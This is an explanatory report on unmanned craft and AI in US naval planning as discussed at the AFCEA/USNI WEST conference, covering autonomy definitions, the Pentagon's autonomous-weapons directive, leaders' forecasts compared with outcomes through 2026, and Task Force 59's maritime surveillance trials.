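# Naval AI and unmanned systems at the AFCEA and US Naval Institute WEST conference

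## What the WEST conference is and what its speakers mean by unmanned and AI

WEST is an annual naval conference and trade exhibition in San Diego, where leaders of the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard meet the companies that supply them. AFCEA International (the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association), which brings together military people and the electronics industry, runs it jointly with the US Naval Institute, a private society that publishes on naval affairs. GovEvents' *WEST Conference and Exhibition* listing describes both as non-profit membership associations that do not lobby. Since 2021, much of the talk at WEST has been about unmanned craft and the uses of artificial intelligence (AI) at sea. Speakers use the same few words for very different systems, from a radio-controlled speedboat to software that could choose a target, so their forecasts are hard to interpret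 unless those words are defined.

### Three days in San Diego

The conference runs for three days early each year at the San Diego Convention Center. The 2024 meeting was the 34th, according to *NAVWAR Stresses Need for Disruption, Creativity in Information Warfare at WEST 2024* (Chen, 2024), a report for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR), which supplies the Navy's networks and information systems. A Navy photographer's caption, *AFCEA WEST 2026* (McCann, 2026), gives 2026 as the 36th year. The dates and themes below come from Chen (2024), NIWC Pacific (the Navy's information warfare laboratory in San Diego), and *NAVWAR Highlights Readiness and Sailor Self-Sufficiency as Top Priorities at 2026 WEST* (Chen, 2026).

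| Year | Dates | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13–15 February | "Are acquisition and readiness on pace to meet global security demands?" |
| 2025 | 28–30 January | "The future is now, are we advancing operational capabilities that pace the threat?" |
| 2026 | 10–12 February | "Sustaining Maritime Dominance: Warfighting Readiness for the Future Fight" |

The next meeting runs from 16 to 18 February 2027, and the San Diego Convention Center's *WEST 2027* notice lists it as closed to the public. Military and government staff register free. *The Navy-After-Next* (Galdorisi, 2026) gives the one specific figure for the conference's size, over 10,000 registered attendees in 2026, though some presumably did not come. NIWC Pacific wrote only of "thousands" in 2025.

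AFCEA/USNI listed 134 sessions for 2026, including coffee breaks, registration hours and the talks of a Navy symposium on digital warfare in the same building. The keynotes are held on the main stage. In 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations (CNO, the US Navy's most senior officer), opened with a briefing on his new strategy, the *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions*, and Navy Secretary John Phelan gave the closing remarks. Panels of an hour or more and a long lunchtime town hall with the service chiefs took place between the two. Companies had twenty-minute "Innovation Showcase" slots in one of the exhibition halls.

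Officials also take questions from the audience. In 2024 Rear Admiral Doug Small, then head of NAVWAR, answered questions about software in a small theatre on the exhibition floor. Reporters sit in the audience and meet some speakers in separate press sessions. A remark "from WEST" may therefore come from a prepared keynote, a panel, or an answer to a reporter. Off-the-cuff answers are often more informative than prepared remarks, but less settled as policy.

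### What a speech there is worth

Speeches at WEST are useful evidence because they are on the record and the speakers usually have some power over the matter. A CNO shapes the Navy's budget request, though Congress decides what the Navy gets. Programme managers, the officers who run the purchase of a particular system, know its condition better than almost anyone. NAVSEA (2025), the command that builds and buys the Navy's ships, announced a panel that year on robotic and autonomous systems, the Navy's collective name for unmanned craft in the air, on the surface and under water. The admiral in charge of unmanned vessels and small warships was to moderate, and the four panellists were all captains who managed programmes. The line-up included no tester, auditor or congressional analyst, and the four captains had little reason to volunteer bad news.

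The other half of the audience wants to sell to the Navy. At the 2024 conference, by Chen's count, more than 50 representatives of three Navy purchasing offices held over 175 sessions with more than 170 companies. Around 250 companies met officials from the same offices in 2025. In 2026, a showcase session held at the same time as the service chiefs' town hall offered advice on how to "Build Winning Sales Plans for the Department of Navy".

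A conference speech is good evidence of what a leader wanted at the time, but it does little to show that a machine works. An admiral who tells suppliers that the Navy wants many unmanned vessels is partly asking them to spend their own money before a contract exists. An optimistic number serves that purpose whether or not the budget follows. Small's remarks on the 2024 acquisition panel are weak evidence for a different reason. He complained of supply chain trouble and "exorbitant prices", and said that a focus on unmanned systems and autonomy would let the Navy deliver "faster and more effectively". The remarks Chen reported include no date, quantity or cost, so no later event could count against the claim.

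Much of the coverage also comes from interested parties. *SIGNAL* is AFCEA's magazine, and USNI News, though it does serious reporting, belongs to the Naval Institute. The Navy's press releases are reliable for names and dates but otherwise promotional. The 2024 release and the 2026 photo caption share, word for word, a sentence calling WEST "the only event" of its kind. *NAVIFOR Showcases Information Warfare Dominance at AFCEA WEST 2026* (Rodriguez, 2026) lists the same new master's degree in AI twice among one command's achievements. An official transcript, where one exists, is a better source for what a speaker said, and a reporter or reviewer with no stake in the conference is a better source for whether it was true.

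### The craft

"Unmanned" means that nobody is aboard. Many writers, including Galdorisi, now prefer "uncrewed". Neither word indicates how many people the craft needs elsewhere or what it can do without them.

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that sails without a crew. The small ones are speedboats, such as the Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, which is about 16 feet (5 metres) long. Galdorisi's examples are three boats made by MARTAC, the T12, T24 and T38, whose model numbers roughly match their length in feet. Boats of this size are cheap enough to buy in quantity, and the Pentagon calls them "attritable", meaning that a commander can accept losing some. Their range is limited, so someone has to carry them close to where they will work, launch them, refuel them and recover them. One company used its 2026 showcase slot to present automated launch, recovery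 and replenishment at sea.

Medium USVs are ships, large enough to cross an ocean and carry large sensors or, in principle, missiles. Sea Hunter, which began as a project of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a slender hull about 132 feet (40 metres) long with an outrigger on each side. Seahawk is a later vessel of similar design and size. Losing an armed ship of this size would be an incident, not just an expense as it would be with a 16-foot boat. A forecast that gives a single total for "unmanned vessels" of all sizes therefore means little.

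Underwater vehicles vary even more in size. The smallest are torpedo-shaped and light enough for two sailors to lift, while the Orca, the Navy's largest, measures about 85 feet (26 metres) with its cargo section fitted. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle has to operate on its own for long stretches. Unmanned aircraft include the MQ-4C Triton, a long-endurance patrol plane with a wingspan of about 130 feet (40 metres), and the MQ-25 Stingray, a tanker with a wingspan of 75 feet (23 metres) that will fly from carriers to refuel other aircraft.

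### Who steers and who decides

An operator ashore or on another ship steers a remotely controlled boat by watching a video feed and working the throttle and rudder over a radio or satellite link. The operator makes all the judgements, and can't act on them without the link. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this dependence "the tether". Jamming, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, and most of today's unmanned systems are then useless.

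With automated navigation, the operator sets a route or patrol area, and software holds the course, monitors the radar and cameras, and turns to avoid other ships. A person still chooses where the boat goes and why. Autonomous choice of action goes much further. The operator gives the craft a goal, and the craft plans its own route, navigates without satellite positioning, identifies what it is looking for and decides what to do about it. Bondar and Mande write that no one has yet fielded a craft that does all of this on board, and that a Russian drone, the V2U, comes closest. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement and typical of how loosely even specialists use the word "autonomous".

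One vessel can also combine different degrees of autonomy. A boat may cross a bay by itself and still need a human to fire its gun, so it helps to specify which functions are autonomous. The titles of WEST sessions don't make this clear. Those in 2026 included "Unmanned Systems for the High-end Fight", "Interoperable Autonomous Systems" and "Multi-Domain Autonomy", and nothing in the titles shows whether these are different things. Craft without a crew on board still need people to operate them. CSIS found that a typical strike in Ukraine with a single first-person-view drone, a small aircraft flown through its own camera, takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. A navy that hopes to use fewer sailors needs the second and third degrees of autonomy, because the first mostly moves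 the sailor from the vessel to shore.

### The jobs given to AI

AI and autonomy are also separate. A boat that follows a list of waypoints is automated, but it needs only ordinary programming, and many AI systems don't control a vehicle at all. Lawfare noted that the Pentagon's policy didn't clearly distinguish the two until it was revised in 2023.

Speakers on naval AI have four main jobs in mind. One is steering, where machine-learning software identifies objects such as buoys, fishing boats and ferries from camera and radar data, estimates where each is heading and picks a safe course.

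Sorting sensor data is the AI task closest to everyday use. A navy that watches a busy strait collects far more radar tracks, images and radio signals than its analysts can look at. Software can match each radar contact against the identity signal that merchant ships broadcast, learn what normal traffic looks like and show a person the unusual cases, such as a tanker that has gone silent or stopped where tankers do not stop. The Navy calls the result maritime domain awareness, which means knowing what is moving at sea, where it is and what it is probably doing. This was the main job of Task Force 59, the unit in Bahrain that used unmanned craft and AI together.

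Predictive maintenance is less exciting but may be more valuable. Software compares an engine's temperature, vibration and oil readings with records from engines that later failed, and warns the crew to change a part before it breaks. This is especially relevant to unmanned ships because they have no engineer aboard to hear a bad bearing.

Speakers also use "AI" for software that advises commanders by merging many feeds into one picture, proposing which ship or drone should take which task, or simulating a plan. Listeners have to notice whether a speaker is describing a current or a planned use of AI. At WEST 2025, NIWC Pacific showed a tool that builds simulations from real-world data for training and mission planning. Its project manager, Nadil Lopez, said the team was "exploring how AI and ML" (machine learning) could extend it. The AI was a planned addition to the tool, but a hurried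 report could easily have described it as an existing feature.

Much of the AI at WEST does none of these jobs. By mid-afternoon on the second day of the 2026 conference, AFCEA/USNI had scheduled a dozen sessions with AI in the title. Judging by their titles, roughly two thirds dealt with computer networks, cyber security or software, including one on modernising back-office business systems. Such products may be worth buying, but they aren't evidence that AI is changing how the fleet fights, and a count of how often people mention AI at WEST would include them.

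### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The conference vocabulary is loose, but Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), formally defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need.

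The directive does not ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare found widespread confusion about this both inside and outside the Pentagon. It does not apply to mines or to unarmed craft, however sophisticated their navigation. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, need no senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a deployed unmanned vessel by shooting at objects rather than people, though for crewed ships this exemption covers only sudden or massed attacks. The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be small. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if the operator selects "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", but if the operator names only a class of ship and leaves the weapon to find examples, it is autonomous and needs both reviews.

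These terms come from the text of 25 January 2023, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed as the latest version in March 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. Readers relying on the details may want to check for a later text.

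The argument over that update concerns the fourth job, advice to commanders. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it directs, because they think people still picture a drone when they read the rule. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, argues for tightening the existing terms instead. The second view looks stronger on the wording alone, since a program and a missile that together select and strike a target without an operator already seem to meet the 2023 definition. Neither a definition focused on drones nor one focused on software settles the harder case, in which software finds, identifies and ranks the targets and times the shot. Under the present text, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides to select each target.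 When there are many targets and little time, how much the operator really decides depends on the ship's training and staffing.

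## Public forecasts: what Navy leaders said at WEST and what happened

Seven admirals made predictions or promises about the future fleet at WEST between 2022 and 2026. Several gave dates, some of which had passed by December 2026.

### 2022: a fleet of over 500 ships

On 18 February 2022 Admiral Michael Gilday, then CNO, told the audience that the Navy needed over 500 ships. Defense One's *Expect a Navy Fleet Plan of 500 Ships, CNO Says* (2022) gives his list: 12 aircraft carriers, 9 large amphibious ships, 19 or 20 smaller ones, 60 destroyers, 50 frigates, 70 attack submarines, 12 ballistic missile submarines, roughly 100 support ships and, further ahead, probably 150 unmanned vessels. Those figures add up to 483 at most. Gilday also wanted about 30 light amphibious vessels to move Marines between islands, which would bring the crewed combat ships to about 263 and the whole fleet to about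 513, of which 29 per cent would be unmanned.

Gilday cited Battle Force 2045, a 2020 study led by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and two exercises. One exercise took place in the summer of 2021, and the other had just involved some 100 unmanned craft in the Fifth Fleet's waters in the Middle East. A listener could reasonably have concluded that the exercises helped produce the number.

Gilday told reporters something different the same day. When one asked where the figures came from, he said they rested on the 2020 study, according to the U.S. Navy's transcript, *CNO Gilday Media Availability During WEST 2022* (2022). "There's nothing new about those numbers", he said, although the exercises were refining them.

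The Fifth Fleet exercise is therefore very weak evidence for the total. An exercise in early 2022 can't have produced a figure that dates from 2020. At most it could have given Gilday a reason to drop the figure, and he mentioned no result that would have done so. A few weeks of trials also couldn't show whether the Navy needs 150 unmanned vessels rather than 80 or 300, since that depends on their cost, how often they break down and which war the Navy expects to fight.

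When a reporter asked about medium USVs for mine warfare, Gilday answered that the exercise had given him "a lot more faith" in small craft, which the Navy might use in higher numbers. A mothership, a large vessel that serves as their floating base, would repair them and change their equipment. If he was right, the Navy should have reconsidered the mix of vessels in its plan, and possibly the total.

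Gilday also qualified the 500 figure more than the headlines suggested. He called it a requirement, gave 2040 as the endpoint, and said the Navy would not reach it "unless everything else comes with it". He meant sailors, spare parts and weapons, which the Navy had cut during an earlier budget squeeze to keep building ships.

Nobody can judge this forecast before 2040. The crewed fleet was well short in February 2024, with 292 ships against a requirement of more than 380, according to Eckstein (2024), in *Franchetti confident prototypes will usher in manned-unmanned fleet*. The planned number of crewed ships has also changed. Military Times (2023) put it at about 373, and Galdorisi, in *A Concept of Operations for Achieving a Navy Fleet of 500 Ships*, gives 350 for later plans. The unmanned figure stayed at 150 throughout, which suggests it was a round planning number more than a calculated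 one.

Gilday made a less noticed forecast at the same press session that has been more accurate. He said robots and aircraft would take over mine warfare, leaving few separate minesweeping units. In October 2026 Hung Cao, the acting Navy Secretary, said the Navy had used unmanned underwater vehicles to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz (The Maritime Executive, *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, 2026). Cao is not a neutral source, but this was a real operation rather than a trial.

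### 2023: unmanned craft with the carriers

Gilday returned on 16 February 2023 with a nearer-term forecast. He said the Navy would begin to deploy unmanned craft with carrier strike groups (an aircraft carrier, its aircraft and its escorting ships) "probably within the next four or five years". He expected the same for amphibious ready groups, the formations that carry Marines. Four to five years from the speech is February 2027 to February 2028.

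He argued mainly that the Navy needed to spread across the Pacific and could do so faster with a mix of crewed and unmanned vessels. This explains why he wanted the craft but gives no reason to expect them in four years rather than ten. He came closer to justifying the date when he said that work on medium vessels with jamming and command equipment was "happening now", and that the Navy had begun to use unmanned craft and AI on a real problem, tracking what moves on the sea.

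Gilday's forecast came true a few months before the period he had given, when a medium USV sailed with the Theodore Roosevelt strike group in the autumn of 2026. He had spoken only of beginning to deploy such craft, so a single vessel is enough to fulfill the forecast. The forecast for amphibious groups is still unresolved.

### 2024: three phases and a squadron

Admiral Lisa Franchetti, Gilday's successor as CNO, stood by a longer timetable of three five-year budget periods on 13 February 2024. The Navy would build prototypes and experiment in fiscal years 2024 to 2028, buy vessels through established programmes and begin using them in 2029 to 2033, and operate unmanned systems "at speed and scale" after that. She cited experiments in the Middle East, Latin America and the Pacific as evidence that "the promise of unmanned is actually here". Eckstein noted that most of the systems were still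 one-off prototypes.

The Navy has started buying well ahead of this schedule. On 29 September 2026, two years before fiscal 2029 begins, it announced awards to three companies for 30 medium USVs, at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*), or about $1.2 billion in total. The companies, Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies, won the awards after a first phase of testing at sea (Naval Today, 2026, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*). The Navy used "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the usual purchasing rules.

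Ordering vessels early does not guarantee an early fleet, however. Franchetti's second phase also included using the vessels, and her third depends on crews ashore, networks, repair and doctrine, which money for hulls does not cover. The forecast gives no number for "at scale", so people may still disagree in 2034 about whether the Navy achieved it.

The next day Admiral Samuel Paparo, then head of the Pacific Fleet, promised a second squadron of unmanned surface vessels by May. The Navy had set up its first such unit in 2022. Paparo said sailors, not contractors, would operate the new squadron's craft. C4ISRNet (2024) reported that a primary goal of the Navy's unmanned work was to avoid risking sailors' lives unnecessarily, and that Paparo did not want to send people to do dangerous work "that a machine can do better, faster and more cheaply".

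The Navy created the squadron in May 2024, the month Paparo had promised. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *Meet the Navy's newest sea drone squadron*, reported on the new unit on 24 May, and Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USVRON 3 Holds Change of Command* (2025) confirms that its first commander, Captain Derek Rader, took charge that month. The promise was easy to keep, because the Navy had three months and can create a squadron by issuing an order and assigning people to it. Creating the squadron doesn't show whether its boats worked well. Paparo told the audience that the Navy kept much of its unmanned work quiet so that an enemy could not prepare for it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the parts he considered most impressive.

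### 2025: a keel and a late aircraft

Admiral Stephen Koehler, who had succeeded Paparo at the Pacific Fleet, opened the 2025 conference on 28 January. Axios' *U.S. Navy leaders agree* quotes him as saying that the Navy was already "laying the keel for the hybrid fleet", a fleet that combines crewed ships and unmanned vessels. Laying the keel is the first stage of building a ship, and the phrase does not specify a date.

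Koehler did mention one deadline. One of the seven targets in Franchetti's September 2024 plan, together called Project 33, was to integrate robotic and autonomous systems across the fleet by 2027. AFCEA's *U.S. Pacific Fleet Commander Calls To 'Embrace the Red'* (2025) lists the signs of progress he cited: a new enlisted job called robotics warfare specialist, squadrons for surface and underwater craft, and a first refuelling test at sea for a Pentagon project to design ships with no provision for a crew. These were real steps, and by April 2026 one of the new specialists was operating a medium USV alongside a carrier group. But Koehler did not say whether "integrate across the fleet" meant a drone on every ship or a few squadrons available to every region. The target is still open, and people may disagree even after 2027 about whether the Navy met it.

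Vice Admiral Daniel Cheever, the commander of Naval Air Forces, gave firm dates for the MQ-25, the Navy's new unmanned refuelling aircraft. "We will fly MQ-25 in '25. You can quote me on that", he said, and he promised to "get that thing on the carrier in '26". The Navy had already installed a control room for the aircraft on one carrier, which was a fair reason to think that the ships would be ready but little evidence that the aircraft would be.

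The first MQ-25A built to production standard flew on 25 April 2026, nearly four months after Cheever's deadline. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy's MQ-25 Stingray Completes First Flight* (2026) confirms that the plan had been to fly by the end of 2025. Navy and Boeing pilots on the ground controlled the aircraft for about two hours over Illinois, according to Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026). The Navy approved a first small production run on 19 May (U.S. Navy, 2026). Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (2026) reported a second flight on 10 July.

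Four months is a short delay for a military aircraft, but it affects the later promises. Franchetti had told WEST in 2024 that the MQ-25 was on track for initial operational capability, when a first unit can use the aircraft for its real job, in 2026. The aircraft had made two test flights by July, both from an airport on land, so it was almost certainly going to miss that date. By early December, no report had appeared of an MQ-25 aboard a carrier, although the Navy has continued to prepare its carriers. In August, Barrett (2026) reported in *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center* that the ship was the first with a built-in control centre for the aircraft.

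### 2026: the hedge strategy

Admiral Caudle, the current CNO, released his *Fighting Instructions* at the Naval War College in Rhode Island on 9 February, a day before his WEST keynote. They cover how the Navy organises, trains, equips and fights, and include unmanned craft under what he calls the hedge strategy.

The strategy begins with a shortage of carrier strike groups. Before a group can deploy, its ships go through maintenance, basic training, training together and certification, a cycle the document calls the "standard model" (Fabey, 2026, *CNO offers new 'fighting instructions' as force framework*). The Navy therefore has to own several groups to keep one at sea, and late repairs leave even fewer available. Caudle had complained of the shortage at the Apex Defense conference in January, where he named jobs he thought could be done without a carrier: guarding choke points (the narrow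 straits that shipping has to use), protecting sea lanes, hunting submarines, maritime domain awareness and reconnaissance. He said he did not "need a strike group to do all those" (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Navy to experiment with tailored force pairing with Theodore Roosevelt deployment*).

His second reason, which he added at WEST, was that big formations no longer guarantee a win. *Lacking 'overmatch', US Navy must depend on tailored forces with enhanced command-and-control* (Fabey, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Navy can't rely on "mass dominance alone". Useful weapons are now cheap enough for weaker opponents to buy, and the Navy may have to fight more than one strong opponent at once.

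Caudle's answer is the tailored force, a formation that the Navy assembles and certifies for one mission or region. As a hypothetical example, it might send a small warship with some reconnaissance boats and mine-hunting vehicles to a threatened strait, and keep the carrier for a job that needs its aircraft. Tailored offsets are relatively cheap capabilities that the Navy buys to make up for a particular weakness. AFCEA's *What the Navy's New Hedge Strategy Means for Industry* (2026) lists USVs that the Navy can afford to lose and replace, unmanned undersea systems, mine warfare and low-cost defence against drones. Caudle doesn't always distinguish the two, and a January note from the U.S. Navy describes both with a single list of platforms, weapons and logistics.

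None of this replaces the carriers, destroyers and submarines, which Caudle calls the main battle force. The word "hedge" is apt because the Navy still relies mainly on large ships and buys something cheaper in case they are too few or in the wrong place.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense criticizes the *Fighting Instructions* for giving no minimum size for the main battle force and no quantity of offsets that would be enough. This gap is serious because, without a minimum, a future budget could cut destroyers, with tailored forces cited as the replacement, which is the outcome a hedge should prevent. Caudle told reporters that he had written a framework and deliberately left out some regions and platforms, and a classified campaign plan may contain the numbers. But unlike Gilday, who gave a list, he has still given outsiders nothing to measure him against.

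The strategy also changes how command works. Caudle expects an enemy to disrupt communications, so he wants commanders at sea to understand the mission and act on it without constant instructions from above. This makes sense for a captain with a crew, but it does not help a remotely controlled boat that has lost its link unless the boat's software can carry on. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the same problem for a drone whose controlling ship is lost. The more the Navy relies on unmanned craft in its tailored forces, the more this plan depends on a level of autonomy that few of them have.

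When an audience member complained that the Navy was the only service without an AI strategy, Caudle replied that an old one existed and was still valid. But he was dissatisfied with progress, saying "We're not there yet," and gave no date for getting there. Two years earlier, Franchetti had told the same conference that the fleet was using AI to decide when equipment needed maintenance. Both statements can be true, since one working use is far from AI throughout the fleet, but Caudle's is the better guide to the Navy's overall progress.

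### The Theodore Roosevelt and Seahawk

Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commands the Pacific Fleet's surface ships, told reporters at WEST on 10 February 2026 that a medium unmanned surface vessel (USV) would deploy with the Theodore Roosevelt strike group later that year. The Navy would assess how the two worked together, then try a different pairing with the next group. "We're going to do this for every strike group now", he said. He also suggested that small reconnaissance boats might later work from littoral combat ships, which are small, fast coastal warships.

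Captain Garrett Miller had announced the basic plan a month earlier, at the Surface Navy Association symposium in January, when he said a medium vessel would join a strike group, according to Breaking Defense's *No longer 'experimental'* (2026). Miller also expected nearly half of the Navy's surface vessels to be unmanned by 2045, a far higher share than in Gilday's list, but he did not make that forecast at WEST either.

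The group rehearsed in the spring. In a Navy photograph that Plummer took on 19 April (*Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, 2026), a robotics specialist operates Seahawk by remote control. Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* reported that the vessel also practised taking fuel from a Navy tanker off southern California. It later practised taking fuel from a destroyer.

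The carrier strike group did deploy with a medium USV, as Cao announced at an Army conference on 14 October. He gave the date as 8 October, but some accounts have the carrier leaving San Diego in late September. The Navy would not tell Vincent which vessel it was (*US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, 2026). There is little doubt that it was Seahawk, because Leidos, which built Seahawk, had said on 8 September that the vessel was operating with the group, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). According to The Maritime Executive, no carrier group had previously deployed with an unmanned vessel too large to stow on a ship.

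Cao called the vessel a "force multiplier" and told his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but Leidos delivered Seahawk in 2021 without weapons, mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not disclosed what it carries now. Leidos says Seahawk can follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, steer around forbidden areas, switch communications links if one fails and keep to its route without GPS. These abilities suit the job, but the list comes from the manufacturer and does not show how often a sailor had to take over during the voyage.

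The Navy had published no lessons from the deployment by early December. In Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, experts had said the deployment could lay the foundation for a concept of operations, a written account of how the Navy will use, command, supply and repair such vessels. Three weeks after the reported sailing date, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) still called how the Navy would use them a key question.

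The Navy chose builders for its 30 new vessels nine days before the deployment date that Cao gave, so a voyage that was supposed to show how to use medium USVs came too late to influence that choice. Leidos is not among the three winners, so Seahawk's lessons about engines and breakdowns may not apply to the new designs, though those about refuelling, communications and keeping formation probably will. The voyage also tests only part of Caudle's idea, because he wants tailored forces largely for missions without a strike group and Seahawk sailed with one.

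| Speaker at WEST | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gilday, 2022 | Over 500 ships by 2040, about 150 of them unmanned | Open |
| Gilday, 2023 | Unmanned craft begin to deploy with carrier strike groups by 2027 or 2028 | Met early, with one vessel |
| Franchetti, 2024 | Prototypes in fiscal 2024–28, purchases in 2029–33, then operation at scale | First large order two years early; the rest open |
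| Franchetti, 2024 | MQ-25 operational in 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| Paparo, 2024 | Second USV squadron by May 2024 | Met |
| Koehler, 2025 | Robotic systems integrated across the fleet by 2027 | Open, with no clear measure |
| Cheever, 2025 | MQ-25 flies in 2025 | Missed; flew on 25 April 2026 |
| Cheever, 2025 | MQ-25 on a carrier in 2026 | Not reported |
| McLane, 2026 | Medium USV sails with the Theodore Roosevelt group in 2026 | Met; no lessons published |
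| McLane, 2026 | A new pairing for every later strike group | Open |

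## Exercises and deployments: Task Force 59 and AI for watching the sea

At WEST 2023 Admiral Gilday said that if smugglers move arms or people by sea from Iran to Yemen, "we can't see that unless we have some type of sensor coverage", according to Military Times. Unmanned craft might help to provide that coverage. The Fifth Fleet doesn't have enough crewed ships to watch all its waters. Those waters cover about 2.5 million square miles and include three choke points, the Strait of Hormuz, the Suez Canal and the Bab al-Mandeb, according to *Fifth Fleet Commander Explains the Role of Unmanned, A.I. in Middle East* (2022), a release from NAVCENT, the Navy's Middle East command.

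Task Force 59 was its attempt to fill the gap. The unit works from Bahrain and from Aqaba in Jordan. The Cipher Brief's *What We Know About Future Maritime Wars* reports that the unit had 21 early members, ten of them reservists with civilian jobs to return to.

### From a camera to a warship

The method starts with a USV that can stay at sea for weeks. The best-known early example was the Saildrone Explorer, a 23-foot wind-driven boat with solar-powered sensors. It stays in an assigned area and records what passes.

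The boat then sends its pictures and data to a control room ashore. Task Force 59 wanted a "mesh" network, in which each craft can relay data for the others, so that a boat out of range of the shore can still send its pictures back.

Software ashore turns the pictures into a list of vessels. In a February 2023 exercise with the United Arab Emirates, five USVs filmed passing ships, and AI programs helped to detect, identify and classify them, according to NAVCENT's *U.S., UAE Naval Forces Complete First-Ever Bilateral Unmanned Exercise* (2023). With enough of these records, the software can also flag unusual traffic, such as a fishing boat that stops at night beside a larger vessel, far from any fishing ground.

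A person checks the alert, and if it still looks odd, the fleet sends a crewed ship, because a Saildrone can't board a vessel. The saving comes from sending the ship to a known position instead of having it search. *US Navy 'operationalizes' drones in 4th Fleet exercise* (Eckstein, 2023) reported that Colombia's navy, which has the same problem, was wearing out its fastest ships on patrols with no clear destination.

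### The trials of 2022

International Maritime Exercise 2022 began on 31 January and ran for 18 days. Ten nations brought more than 80 unmanned systems and used them in 14 scenarios. Gilday's figure of "some 100" at WEST was somewhat high. According to *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (Oliverio, 2026), the unmanned vessels identified training targets and passed the information to command centres ashore. This was a fair test of the boats and their links but a weak test of using them to watch the sea, because a target put out by the organisers is much easier to find than a smuggler who is trying to look like everyone else.

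Digital Horizon, at the end of the year, was smaller and more technical. It lasted three weeks and used 15 systems, 10 of them new to the region. At the Surface Navy Association symposium in January 2023, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then commander of the Fifth Fleet, said that the craft had formed a working mesh network and that one person could control several of them from a single display, reportedly with AI helping to manage the information. *US Navy Highlights TF 59 Contributions to Fleet's Unmanned Vision*, published by Naval News, reports that he also praised software changes that took hours and hardware changes that took days. These engineering results are useful, but they don't measure how many suspicious vessels the system found.

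The Navy liked to cite its USVs' sailing time, which had passed 10,000 hours by early May 2022 and 30,000 by January 2023, when Cooper declared the unit fully operational, as DefenseScoop's *Navy's Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability* reported. By the autumn of 2023 the total was 55,000 hours, Fifth Fleet spokesman Commander Rick Chernitzer said in a local newspaper report that Zawya carried.

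The boats logged 20,000 hours between May 2022 and January 2023, a period of about 6,000 hours, so on average a little over three were at sea at any moment. In 2023 the average was about four. The endurance of individual boats is more impressive. By May 2022, two had each spent more than 100 days in a row at sea. The hours are good evidence that small unmanned boats can survive in the Gulf, but three or four boats at a time are still too few to form a surveillance network.

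### One hundred vessels by the summer of 2023

In early 2022, the Fifth Fleet set a goal of having 100 USVs patrol the region by summer 2023. Cooper expected partner countries to pay for most of them (Burgess 2022, *NAVCENT Commander*).

The fleet did not reach its goal by the deadline. In February 2023 it announced that it and its partners were approaching the halfway point, according to NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Welcomes New Commander during Ceremony in Jordan*, published a month later. In the autumn, after the deadline, Chernitzer still said "We're about halfway there". He said the fleet expected to exceed the goal, but the count had barely moved in eight months.

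The target had also become easier to meet. In November 2022 General Erik Kurilla, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM, which runs all American forces in the region), gave the date as "this time next year" and counted underwater craft as well, according to Shephard Media's *US aiming for 100-strong fleet of uncrewed vessels in Middle East*. At least 80 per cent of the total was to come from partners. Depending on other governments' budgets made the goal risky, and there appears to be no later announcement that the fleet reached it.

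### How much of the sea 100 boats can see

In May 2022, Cooper said a network of partners could raise shared maritime domain awareness "by 30 or 40 times". Two months earlier, he had put the gain so far at two or three times. He gave no baseline or unit on either occasion, so the claim needs some arithmetic before anyone can test it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each USV detects everything within 10 miles. It would cover a circle of π × 10², or about 314 square miles. With no overlap, 100 USVs would cover about 31,400 square miles, or about 1.3 per cent of the Fifth Fleet's 2.5-million-square-mile area.

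The 10-mile range is an assumption, but the share of the area covered stays small even with a better sensor. Cooper also said that two USVs and a crewed warship could form a radar barrier 100 miles wide, which implies a range of about 17 miles each. At that range, 100 boats would cover 3.5 per cent of the area. He also said that the price of a destroyer would buy or lease around 2,000 Saildrones. At 10 miles each, even that many would cover only a quarter of the area at any one time.

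One hundred such boats could multiply the total watched area by 30 only if the fleet and its partners had been watching about 1,080 square miles beforehand. A single warship with a radar range of 20 miles covers more than that. If the claim refers to area across the whole region, it is almost certainly wrong.

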